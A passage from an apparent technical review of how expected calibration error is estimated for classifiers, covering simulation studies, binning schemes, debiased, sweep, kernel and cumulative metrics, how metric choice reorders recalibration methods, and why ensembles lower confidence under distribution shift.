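The rank estimate can detect any pattern of miscalibration, but it is much less sensitive than the signed gap to uniform overconfidence. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with confidences near 0.8 and is right 70% of the time. By a limit theorem in Chatterjee and Barber's paper, the rank estimate would have a standard error of about 0.005 if the model were calibrated, so its expected value here, 0.01, is only two standard errors from 0. The signed gap is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.013, which puts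 it nearly eight standard errors from 0. The rank estimate is needed when the gap changes sign, because the signed gap or a wide bin could average it away.

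## Simulations where the true error is known

Researchers cannot check an ECE score on real data against the true calibration error, because a finite test set only lets them estimate that error. In a simulation, they choose the probability of being correct at each confidence level, so they can calculate the true error and measure how far ECE is from it. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, designed such a simulation to resemble the image classifiers on which researchers usually report ECE.

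### Building a network with a known error

The simulations were based on ten published sets of network outputs: four from networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), four on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Only the top-class confidences and whether each prediction was correct were kept from each set, and two curves were fitted to these data.

The first is a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, which describes how often each confidence occurs. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 its mean is 0.98. The second is a calibration curve, which gives the accuracy at each confidence. Roelofs and colleagues tried several simple formulas with at most two parameters and kept the one that fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the winner was

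$$1-\text{accuracy}=e^{-0.11}\,(1-\text{confidence})^{0.28}$$

which gives an accuracy of 0.53 at confidence 0.90 and 0.75 at confidence 0.99.

Together the two curves determine the true calibration error. To simulate a test set of 200 predictions, one draws 200 confidences from the beta distribution and makes each prediction correct with the probability that the calibration curve gives. Roelofs and colleagues scored 1,000 such test sets for each setting and subtracted the true error from the average score to get the estimator's bias.

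The simulated networks only approximate the real ones. Scores on simulated data differed from scores on the original outputs by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. A wide network on CIFAR-10, for example, scored 6.1% on its real outputs and 8.4% in simulation. Roelofs and colleagues call the two sets of scores relatively close, but the differences seem too large for that description. The simulations are better evidence about how estimators behave than about the error of any particular network.

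### Squared gaps make sparse bins matter more

Roelofs and colleagues also depart from ordinary ECE by squaring the gap in each bin, taking the weighted average and then taking the square root. They square the gaps because this makes the score more sensitive to very badly calibrated predictions. In the worked example with 1,000 predictions, the result is 0.109 instead of 0.105, so the choice hardly matters there.

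The choice between squared and absolute gaps matters much more when a model is well calibrated and some bins are nearly empty. For a calibrated model, a bin with confidences near p adds about p(1 − p)/N to the average of the squares, however few predictions it holds, because a small bin's low weight exactly offsets its greater noise. Suppose 190 of 200 predictions have confidences near 0.98 and another, alone in its bin, has confidence 0.5. That one prediction adds about 13 times as much noise as the 190 together, but with absolute gaps it would add only a third as much as they do.

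This affects the study's opening example, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences like those of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. Roelofs and colleagues scored it a million times, each time on 200 predictions with 15 equal-width bins, and it consistently appeared clearly miscalibrated. The beta distribution they published implies an average score of nearly 7%. On the same assumptions, ordinary ECE with absolute gaps, the version most papers report, would average a little under 2%. Both averages are biased upward, since the model's true error is zero.

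The bias shrinks as the true error grows. With 200 predictions, a score of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. With 5,000 predictions, a perfectly calibrated model could still score 2%.

### The number and type of bins

The number of bins with the least bias grew with the sample size. This agrees with the theory, but here too the result depends partly on squaring the gaps. The fitted calibration curve of the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network crosses the diagonal only once, at a confidence of about 0.29. Nearly all predictions lie above that point, where the network is always overconfident. Absolute gaps would not cancel there, so a single bin would miss almost none of the error and would add less noise than fifteen. With squared gaps, a wide bin lowers the score even if the gap varies only in size within it, so extra bins help once there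 are enough data to fill them.

A smooth curve with two parameters can't switch back and forth between overconfidence and underconfidence inside a bin. The simulation can therefore show how noise affects ECE, but it mostly leaves out cancellation, which causes error in the other direction. Roelofs and colleagues defend the assumption of a rising curve by arguing that a network trained on log loss should, with unlimited data, be right more often when it is more confident. They attribute any observed fall in accuracy to sampling or to a mismatch between data sets. Even if this is correct, a rising curve can still cross the diagonal many times.

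Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins on all three data sets and for every binned estimator. The advantage was largest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where most confidences are close to 1 and equal-width binning leaves the lower bins almost empty. Nearly empty bins distort the estimate most when the gaps are squared, so this result may not hold for ordinary ECE.

### How many predictions it takes to detect miscalibration

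Since even a calibrated model scores above 0, Roelofs and colleagues asked how large an error must be to be distinguished from chance using ECE. They used simpler models, with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an accuracy equal to the confidence raised to some power d. The model is calibrated when d = 1 and overconfident when d is larger. They allowed a 5% chance of declaring a calibrated model miscalibrated and counted how often they failed to detect a miscalibrated one.

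Detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 10,000 test images, so a difference of one or two percentage points between well-calibrated networks may be unreliable.

These limits are specific to the simulated models. Their confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes outcomes very noisy. For a calibrated model with such confidences, the chance variance of a single outcome averages 0.167, compared with 0.012 for a calibrated model with the confidences of the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network. The simulated models were also overconfident at every level, which is easier to detect from the signed gap than from any binned score. By a normal approximation, about 5,000 predictions would be enough to detect the same 2% error from the signed gap nine times out of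 ten, and about 200 would be enough for the 10% error.

### The debiased, sweep and kernel estimators

The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin's squared gap, as Kumar and colleagues also proposed. It comes from weather forecasting, where Bröcker and, separately, Ferro and Fricker published it in 2012. Noise raises the average squared gap by its variance, whatever the true gap is. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) explain in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* that with absolute gaps, the excess depends on the true gap, which is unknown. For example, if the true gap is 0.045 and noise raises the average absolute gap to 0.047, similar noise around a true gap of 0.010 can raise the average to 0.025.

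In the worked example, the lowest filled bin has 50 predictions, an accuracy of 0.50 and a squared gap of 0.0025. The estimated noise is 0.5 × 0.5/49 = 0.0051, so the corrected squared gap is −0.0026. In the top bin, which has 600 predictions, the squared gap only falls from 0.0081 to 0.0079. The model's overall score falls from 0.109 to 0.104.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed the sweep estimator themselves. It assumes that accuracy rises with confidence and uses this to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from any bin to the next, then computes the score with the previous number of bins. A small test set usually produces a fall by chance early on, so the method stops at a few bins, while a large one allows more.

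The sweep estimator was the least biased on simulated versions of the ten real networks, all of which were miscalibrated. Its average absolute bias was 0.35, compared with 0.50 for the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins (apparently in percentage points), and its advantage was greatest on small samples. The debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models. These have no calibration error to detect, so each added bin contributes only noise. In one test the best number of bins was four or fewer, and the sweep estimator used more. One might therefore prefer the sweep estimator for a network straight from training and the debiased one after recalibration, though both were less biased than ordinary equal-width binning throughout.

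The kernel estimator, which Zhang, Kailkhura and Han proposed in 2020, replaces bins with weighted averages over neighbouring confidences. It had the least bias of all the estimators on perfectly calibrated models and by far the most on realistic ones. Averaging over a broad neighbourhood cancels chance deviations, which reduces bias when the true gap is 0 everywhere. Roelofs and colleagues attribute the large bias on realistic models to the kernel's shape and the rule for choosing its width, which had worked in tests with smoother distributions of confidence. Most of a real network's confidences are close to 1, where accuracy can change fast. In the formula for the CIFAR-100 network, accuracy rises from 0.53 to 0.75 between confidences of 0.90 and 0.99, and a kernel wide enough for evenly spread confidences would probably blur that rise.

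Bias can also lead to a bad choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues compared temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression. Ordinary ECE picked the right method for 3 networks and the sweep estimator for 7, while guessing would get 3.3 right on average. With only ten networks, the difference between the estimators could be due to chance. The sweep estimator was right wherever ECE was and in four further cases, and a four-to-nil split in either direction would happen one time in eight if the two estimators were equally good. Both estimators picked the wrong method for both ImageNet networks. The study also determined the right method from curves fitted to the recalibrated outputs, so this comparison depends on the same kind of formula as the rest of the study.

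### Simulations without an assumed formula

Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, trained ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression and random forests, on 300 examples of artificial data with two, five or seven classes. The miscalibration arose from training rather than from a calibration curve they had chosen. They took the true error to be the ECE computed with 2,000 bins on two million further examples. This is close but not exact, because if the bins were evenly filled, a calibrated model with confidences near 0.8 would still score about 0.01. They then tested each estimator on samples of 30 to 500 predictions from 540 trained models, using absolute gaps.

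For top-class confidence, Posocco and Bonnefoy's kernel estimator did best at almost every sample size, the opposite of what Roelofs and colleagues found for realistic networks. Both results can hold if the best estimator depends on how the confidences are distributed. When Posocco and Bonnefoy scored the probabilities of every class, most of which lie very close to 0 or 1, their kernel estimator no longer did best. They point out that their rule for setting the kernel's width is known to work badly on such distributions.

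For top-class confidence, equal-mass bins on their own did worse than equal-width ones. The researchers think this is probably because bin edges that move with the sample add variance. Splitting each prediction between the two nearest bins did help. With ten equal-width bins, for example, a confidence of 0.83 counts 80% towards the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 and 20% towards the one below. For the probabilities of every class, combining equal-mass bins with this split gave the most accurate estimates, although the best way to set the number of bins depended on the sample size. Setting the number of bins to the square root of the sample size made it grow slightly too fast, which fits the cube root that theory recommends. Above 300 predictions, many of the estimators performed about equally well.

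For their 2026 benchmark, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers and trained a flexible model to estimate how often the event occurred at each forecast. They treated those estimates as the truth and drew new outcomes from them. The resulting calibration curves need not follow a simple formula, but the flexible model's estimation noise can make them rougher than the real ones. Most methods that fit and score on the same data, as binned ECE does, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. For absolute gaps, fifteen equal-mass bins were about as accurate as V-ECE, while fifteen equal-width bins were significantly less accurate.

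The evidence therefore supports equal-mass bins for squared gaps but is mixed for ordinary ECE. Berta and colleagues' result probably deserves more weight here because they tested samples of roughly 900 to 10,000 predictions, which are closer in size to most published test sets than samples of 30 to 500. They also ranked the eight classifiers on each data set by estimated error. For absolute gaps with two classes, methods that fit and score on the same data produced better rankings than V-ECE, despite their upward bias. A bias that affects all the classifiers similarly may not change their order.

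Removing bias does not necessarily make a single estimate more accurate. Sadatsafavi and colleagues simulated medical prediction models and measured the average absolute gap using a smoothed curve instead of bins. For their best correction, they assumed that the true gaps are the observed ones shrunk by the same factor, and chose the factor at which noise would reproduce the observed average. With one common smoother, this cut the bias on miscalibrated models from 0.0087 to 0.0024, but the typical error of an individual estimate only fell from 0.0127 to 0.0124. The gain was much larger on models with no true error, where the average estimate fell from 0.0245 to 0.0083.

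They also showed how to see the bias on real data, where the true error is unknown. Scoring a fixed model on samples of different sizes from the same patients leaves its true error unchanged, so any systematic change in the score must come from the estimator. A model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack scored 0.0130 on samples of 500 patients and 0.0044 on samples of 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored 0.0120 on samples of 500 from noise alone. The same effect can make a model look worse calibrated for a small minority of patients than for everyone else, even when its true error is the same for both.

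### Simulated ranges on the reliability diagram

Simulation can also show which points on a reliability diagram are too far from the diagonal to be chance. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars for this purpose. One assumes that the model is calibrated, treats each stated confidence as the true chance of being correct, draws new outcomes many times and records the accuracy in each bin. The bar covers the range in which most of these simulated accuracies fall. For the worked example, 90% bars look like this:

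| Bin | Predictions | Range if calibrated | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.44–0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.54–0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.62 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.88 |

The three upper bins are clearly overconfident. The lowest bin is consistent with perfect calibration, and the second lowest is at the edge of its range. The five bars need careful interpretation because even a perfectly calibrated model would have at least one point outside its bar in about 40% of tests.

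The bars don't solve the problem of choosing the bins. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, shows 92 rain forecasts for Niamey with nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins, and the three diagrams look very different. The paper instead uses isotonic regression to set the bins, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. The method sorts the predictions by confidence and merges neighbours whenever accuracy would otherwise go down. If five sorted predictions are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, it merges the second and third, which gives accuracies of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Each flat stretch is a bin, so nobody has to choose the number of bins or their edges. For one of the forecasting systems at Niamey, the method put all forecasts between 17% and 38% in one bin, where it rained 12.5% of the time.

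In simulations with calibrated forecasts, isotonic regression estimated the calibration curve more accurately than 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins at every sample size. In further tests, it was slightly worse only where the true curve was nearly flat. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan also adapted the consistency bars into a continuous band around the diagonal. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses this band by default because it helps readers judge whether a departure from the diagonal could be due to chance alone. The simulated ranges assume that the cases are independent, which may not be true of rain on successive days, for example.

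An ECE computed from isotonic bins still contains noise, because the method uses the same outcomes to set the bins and to calculate the error. Isotonic regression also assumes, as the sweep estimator does, that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. In the data that Kumar and colleagues constructed, the event always happens for the lower forecasts in each bin and never for the higher ones. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups and draw a curve almost exactly on the diagonal.

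## The same predictions scored with different bins

On real data the true calibration error is unknown, but researchers can score the same predictions with different bins. Because the predictions stay fixed, any change in the score comes from the binning. This comparison shows whether a conclusion like "method A is better calibrated than method B" depends on the choice of bins, which most papers make by convention. It doesn't show which score is closer to the true calibration error.

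### Eight recalibration methods in different orders

Nixon and colleagues took one network trained on CIFAR-10 and recalibrated its outputs with eight methods, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression, two forms of histogram binning, and vector and matrix scaling. They then ranked the methods by calibration error using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.37 with equal-width bins and 0.59 with equal-mass bins.

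With eight methods, a correlation of 0.37 means that a method typically moves by 2.6 places when the number of bins changes. At 0.59 it moves by 2.1 places, and between unrelated rankings it would move by 3.2. Equal-mass bins therefore made the rankings steadier, but not steady. (The formula printed in the paper adds up absolute differences in rank, where the standard one squares them. For eight methods the printed version can't fall below 0.62, so the reported values presumably come from the standard one.)

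Each figure is an average over 16 metrics, so neither describes ordinary ECE alone. Nixon and colleagues built 32 metrics from five two-way choices. Besides the type of bin, the choices are whether to use only the top class or every class, whether to pool the classes or score them separately, whether to include or ignore probabilities below 0.01, and whether to take absolute or squared gaps. Metrics that use only the top class had an average correlation of 0.36, against 0.60 for those that use every class. Pooling the classes gave 0.41, against 0.55 for scoring them separately. Ordinary ECE uses the less stable option for every choice except absolute gaps. If the five effects simply added up, its correlation would be about 0.2, though that is a rough guess.

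Nixon and colleagues also ranked the eight methods under each of the 32 metrics. Four of those rankings are shown here, with 1 as the best calibrated:

| Recalibration method | Ordinary ECE | Equal-mass bins | Class by class | Class by class, squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Bootstrap histogram binning | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Temperature scaling fitted to ECE | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
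| Matrix scaling | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Class-conditional histogram binning | 6 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Neural network scaling | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The first two rankings differ only in the type of bin, and their rank correlation is 0.31. Temperature scaling drops from first to fifth. It came first under only four of the 32 metrics, all of them ordinary ECE or close variants with equal-width bins. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one metric. The last two rankings differ only in whether the gaps are squared, and their correlation is −0.40. Class-conditional histogram binning, which sets its bins separately for each class, drops from first to last.

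These rankings come without scores, so some of the methods may have been almost tied. One sign of this is that two equal-mass metrics put the sixth and seventh methods in opposite orders, though they differ only in whether they ignore probabilities below 0.01. That difference can't affect a top-class metric on CIFAR-10, because with ten classes the top probability is at least 0.1. The comparison also covers only one network, and Nixon and colleagues don't state how many bins they used for it.

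Another test ranked ten networks of the same architecture on each of three data sets. The average correlation between metrics was around 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but only about 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and mostly below 0.2 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify almost perfectly. The ten networks probably differ very little in calibration, so there is little for a metric to rank. The equal-width metrics agreed with one another slightly more than the equal-mass ones did on all three data sets, so equal-mass bins had an advantage in these experiments only when the number of bins changed.

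### One recalibrated network with finer bins

Kumar and colleagues tested how much the score of a single recalibrated model depends on the bins. They used VGG16, an older image network that classified 64.3% of ImageNet images correctly. They used 20,000 of the validation images to recalibrate the network with Platt scaling, 5,000 to set the edges of equal-mass bins, and the remaining 25,000 to measure the error. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the error was about 0.02. With finer bins, the measured error was at least twice as high.

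Kumar and colleagues computed a 90% confidence interval for each number of bins from 1,000 bootstrap resamples, test sets drawn at random with replacement from the original one. The rise in measured error with more bins was statistically significant, and CIFAR-10 gave similar results. The main results use squared gaps, but they report that the findings also hold for absolute gaps and for other ways of setting the bins.

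Noise also raises the score when bins get finer, but it would take at least 130 extra bins for noise alone to double the score from 0.02 to 0.04. At an accuracy of 64.3%, noise adds at most 0.23/25,000 to the average squared gap for each extra bin, and the doubling requires an increase of 0.0012.

The choice of bins should affect a recalibrated model's score the most. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with a slope and an intercept, and the intercept brings average confidence into line with accuracy on the held-out data. Any remaining error must then be overconfidence at some levels and underconfidence at others. Wide bins cancel these errors against each other but leave the score of a uniformly overconfident network about the same, so they tend to exaggerate how much of the error recalibration has removed. If a network scores 0.10 before recalibration, a score of either 0.02 or 0.04 afterwards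 is a large improvement, but the difference determines whether the method beats a rival that scores 0.03.

### When the order survives

A more detailed comparison shows how large a difference has to be before it survives rebinning. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-Based Binning*, scored the same recalibrated ImageNet predictions under five schemes. Four used 100 bins, with edges set by equal width, by equal mass, by clustering the predictions, or by a rule that preserves as much information about the correct class as possible. The fifth was a kernel estimate. The scores for top-class confidence under three of the schemes, averaged over five random splits of the data, were:

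| Recalibration method | Equal-width | Equal-mass | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix scaling | 0.0282 | 0.0287 | 0.0324 |
| Vector scaling | 0.0300 | 0.0298 | 0.0365 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0346 | 0.0360 | 0.0292 |
| None | 0.0357 | 0.0345 | 0.0480 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0439 | 0.0452 | 0.0679 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0468 | 0.0434 | 0.0437 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0775 | 0.0772 | 0.0772 |
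| Bayesian binning | 0.2689 | 0.2690 | 0.2756 |

Switching from equal-width to equal-mass bins reversed the order of two pairs of adjacent methods in the ranking. Beta calibration, which fits a three-parameter curve, scored slightly better than no recalibration with equal-width bins and slightly worse with equal-mass bins. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression also swapped places. The two scores in each pair were less than 0.003 apart, and scores varied by about 0.001 to 0.002 between random splits. The rest of the order stayed the same. For instance, temperature scaling scored worse than no recalibration on this network under all five schemes.

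Rebinning can change the order of two methods only if it shifts one score relative to the other by more than the difference between them. No score in the table moved by more than 0.0034 across the four binned schemes, so rebinning could not reverse a difference of 0.01 but could reverse one of 0.001. With the kernel estimate, some scores moved by more than 0.01, and beta calibration ranks first among these methods.

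The size of the shift depends on the data and the bins. Patel and colleagues report that with 25,000 test images and 100 bins, the binning scheme had little effect on the score. On CIFAR-100, with 5,000 test images, one network's score varied with the number of bins both before and after temperature scaling. Histogram binning avoids this problem because it outputs only a limited set of confidences, so its score can be computed without further binning.

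The same reasoning explains why the ranking of methods stayed stable across bin counts in a recent check. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, studied networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, an aerial photograph or a brain scan. They rescored a representative set of five recalibration methods with 20, 30, 40 and 50 equal-width bins, and most methods' scores hardly changed. With 50 bins, the five methods scored 0.012, 0.016, 0.034, 0.035 and 0.045 on the street scenes, so most of them were well separated. The scores also had relatively little noise because every pixel counts as a prediction.

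A score that barely rises from 20 bins to 40 suggests that few errors were cancelling within each of the 20 bins. But Kirscher and colleagues didn't test ten bins, and merging the 20 bins in pairs could still make errors cancel.

In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) repeated their main comparisons with every number of bins from 5 to 25, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four network architectures. They report that most observations stayed the same. The exceptions seem likely to be on CIFAR-10, because the methods' scores were so close there that a small shift could reorder them. In the main results, which used 15 bins, all the methods on CIFAR-10 were within about 0.01 of one another for any given network. On CIFAR-100, the best method scored between 0.07 and 0.09 and the worst between 0.30 and 0.35, depending on the network.

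Quite different metrics can also agree. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes an ImageNet comparison that scored recalibration methods with ECE, a kernel version of ECE, maximum calibration error, the Brier score and a metric without bins. All five ranked the best methods similarly.

### Reversals that the number of bins does not explain

Some of the reversals among the 32 metrics instead occur because the metrics measure different things. Gupta and Ramdas score each predicted class separately, and they use an example to explain why. A model gives two kinds of patient a confidence of 0.6. For the first kind it predicts disease 1 and is right 20% of the time, and for the second it predicts disease 2 and is always right. If the two kinds are equally common, overall accuracy is 0.6 and the true calibration error is 0. The error is 0.4 when each predicted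 disease is scored separately. Finer bins can't separate the two groups, because their confidences are identical.

With ten bins, a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.545 in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, and its overall accuracy there was almost the same. But its accuracy in that bin was about 0.2 when it predicted one of the classes and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

Scoring the same predictions differently can reverse a comparison even when the scores are far apart. In Nixon and colleagues' ImageNet results, each of two recalibration methods did best on the metric that matched its design. Ordinary ECE was 0.067 before recalibration, 0.015 after histogram binning and 0.083 after class-conditional histogram binning, so the class-conditional version made the network worse calibrated by this measure. When they scored each class separately, the three values were 0.224,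 0.181 and 0.156, so the class-conditional version was best.

The weights of the bins also matter, because most predictions in a brain scan are for easy background. Kirscher and colleagues therefore also report a score that weights every non-empty bin equally. On the brain scans, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.340 to 0.007 but raised the equally weighted score from 0.096 to 0.167. They attribute this kind of discrepancy to the background, which dominates both ECE and the loss used to fit the recalibration, while the equally weighted score gives more influence to the rare, uncertain regions near tumours. A doctor would probably care more about those regions, so ECE may be misleading here.

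### Cumulative metrics and the freedom to choose bins

If the choice of bins can decide which method wins, an analyst can look for bins that favour a preferred method. *Towards a data-driven debt collection strategy* (2023), an applied paper, says that choosing among binnings can be confusing and yet "makes all the difference". The results of Patel and colleagues show how selective reporting could work. For the same predictions, beta calibration reduced the error by 3% with equal-width bins, increased it by 4% with equal-mass bins and reduced it by 39% with the kernel estimate, compared with no recalibration.

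ECE is never below the size of the overall signed gap, so an analyst who changes the bins can do little to hide the error of a network that is overconfident throughout. Changing the bins can hide much more of the error in recalibrated models, whose signed gap is close to 0.

Cumulative metrics remove the bins altogether. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022), by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, sorts the predictions by confidence and keeps a running total of the residuals:

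$$C_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(c_j-p_j),\qquad C_0=0$$

Here c<sub>j</sub> − p<sub>j</sub> is the residual of the j-th prediction in the sorted list. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov metric is the largest absolute value the total reaches. The Kuiper metric is the total's highest value minus its lowest.

Each bin contributes to ECE the absolute difference between the running totals at its two edges in the sorted list. The Kuiper metric is therefore the largest contribution that any single bin could make, wherever its edges were. In the worked example with 1,000 predictions, the total falls from 0 to −0.105 (ignoring fluctuations within the bins), so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Kuiper metrics both equal the ECE of 0.105. If the three lowest bins are underconfident instead, the total first rises to 0.021 and then falls to −0.063. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov metric is then 0.063 and the Kuiper metric 0.084,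 while ECE is still 0.105.

Errors that cancel inside a bin are more likely to show up in these metrics. In the earlier example where ten-bin ECE was 0.003 and the true error 0.465, the running total falls to −0.234 before it recovers, so the Kuiper metric is 0.234. The Kuiper metric is also less noisy than ten-bin ECE. For a calibrated model and a large test set, its expected value equals that of ECE with four equal-mass bins. For 1,000 predictions near 0.8, that value is 0.020, compared with 0.032 for ten bins.

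*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), which uses the Kuiper metric to check calibration within subgroups, quotes a stronger claim from Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues. They proved that, in the limit of large samples, binned metrics need an "infinitely higher" density of observations to detect any given kind of miscalibration as reliably as the Kuiper metric. This result about limits doesn't mean that ECE fails on a test set of 10,000. The Kuiper metric has the advantage because it uses a running total, which avoids the trade-off between cancellation and noise that comes with any choice of bins.

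However, a cumulative metric can be much smaller than the true calibration error. The model from the section on proofs has a gap that alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 for 25 full cycles. If its forecasts are evenly spread, the running total rises by 0.004 and falls back in each cycle, so the Kuiper metric would be 0.004 with unlimited data, although the average gap is 0.2. With 10,000 predictions, noise alone would produce a value of about 0.007. The metric would detect the pattern with enough data, but its value would still be a poor guide to how wrong a typical confidence is. ECE is easier to interpret in this respect because it is an average gap.

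A plot of the running total recovers some of the detail. Its slope over any stretch of predictions is the average gap there, so the plot falls where the model is overconfident and rises where it is underconfident. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) gives an example where such a plot reveals an abrupt change in calibration that is hard to see in a reliability diagram.

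Defenders of ECE usually argue that a fixed convention, such as ten equal-width bins for every paper, keeps analysts from choosing the bins, and that a check with other bins shows whether the convention mattered. Gupta and Ramdas, and Kirscher and colleagues, ran such checks by varying the number of bins. Nixon and colleagues found that the type of bin changed the winner, so a thorough check would vary that too. The case for a metric with no settings is stronger when someone has a strong motive to choose favourable ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* mentions compliance with regulations as one such use.

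A fixed convention doesn't prevent people from tailoring a method to the metric. Nixon and colleagues fitted the temperature of an ImageNet network by minimising each of their metrics in turn, then scored the results with ordinary ECE. The average ECE was 0.032 when the fitted metric had equal-width bins, as ECE does, and 0.048 when it had equal-mass bins. Cumulative metrics would be open to the same tailoring, and they still require other choices, such as whether to score only the top class. Letting other people rescore the predictions may be a more useful safeguard. Gupta and Ramdas published their code and used networks that another group had already trained, so a reader who distrusts 15 bins can try ten.

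## Single networks and ensembles under distribution shift

On test images that resemble the training images, calibration methods often differ by less than 0.01 in ECE, and the choice of bins can change which one looks best. The differences are much larger under distribution shift, where ensembles usually score better than single networks, partly because averaging the members' probabilities lowers confidence when they disagree about the most likely class.

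### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose one network gives three classes the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and a second network gives them 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The first network's confidence is 0.90 and the second's is 0.60, so their mean confidence is 0.75. But an ensemble that averages their probabilities gives the classes 0.60, 0.34 and 0.06, so its confidence is 0.60.

An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the mean confidence of its members. Each member gives the ensemble's predicted class at most its own top probability, so the average for that class is at most the average of the top probabilities. The two are equal when every member has the same top class, so averaging lowers confidence below the members' mean only when they disagree about the top class. In the earlier example, three networks gave "cat" 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60, and the ensemble's 0.75 was their mean confidence.

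The members of an ensemble tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Training pushes them towards the same answers on the training images, but each starts from different random weights, and nothing forces them to agree on other kinds of images. If they disagree most on the images they get wrong, the ensemble's confidence falls along with its accuracy, even without labels for the shifted images.

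An ensemble is also usually right more often than its average member, and this reduces overconfidence too. The ensemble's signed gap is

$$g_{\text{ens}}=\bar g-(\bar c-c_{\text{ens}})-(a_{\text{ens}}-\bar a)$$

where g is the signed gap, c is the mean confidence, a is the accuracy, and a bar marks an average over the members. The first bracket is the drop in confidence and the second is the gain in accuracy. Both corrections help when the members are overconfident. When the members are already calibrated, the same corrections make the ensemble underconfident.

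Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the members share. If three networks each give "dog" 0.95 for a blurred cat, so does the ensemble. Researchers therefore have to test how closely disagreement follows error. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the share of images on which two separately trained networks disagree estimates their error rate well. Kirsch and Gal (2022) examined this claim in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, using 25 wide networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the shifted test set they used CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes.

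Error did rise almost in a straight line with disagreement. But as Kirsch and Gal added images on which the members disagreed more, ECE got worse on both test sets, and it was worse overall on the shifted one. Noise can't explain this, because even their smallest group of CINIC-10 images had 50,000 members. Averaging seems to lower confidence on the right images but not by the right amount. (ECE has no sign, so these results don't show whether the amount is too small or too large.)

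They also compared ordinary averaging with voting, in which each member puts all its probability on its top class. Ordinary averaging gave better calibration. If three networks each give "cat" a probability of 0.55, averaging gives a confidence of 0.55, but voting gives a confidence of 1 because it discards the probability each network gave to other classes.

### Two reliability diagrams for the same images

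Suppose the single network in the worked example made its 1,000 predictions on shifted images, and an ensemble classified the same images. The numbers for the ensemble are also invented:

| Bin | Single: predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | Ensemble: predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
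| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.54 | +0.11 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.62 | +0.13 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.74 | +0.01 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.71 | +0.15 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.88 | +0.09 | 450 | 0.96 | 0.94 | +0.02 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.889 | 0.784 | +0.105 | 1,000 | 0.8365 | 0.822 | +0.0145 |

In the diagram, circles mark the single network and crosses mark the ensemble, again rounded to the grid:

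```
accuracy
1.00 |                                        .
0.95 |                                    .x
0.90 |                                .     o
0.85 |                            .x
0.80 |                        .
0.75 |                    x
0.70 |                .            o
0.65 |            x
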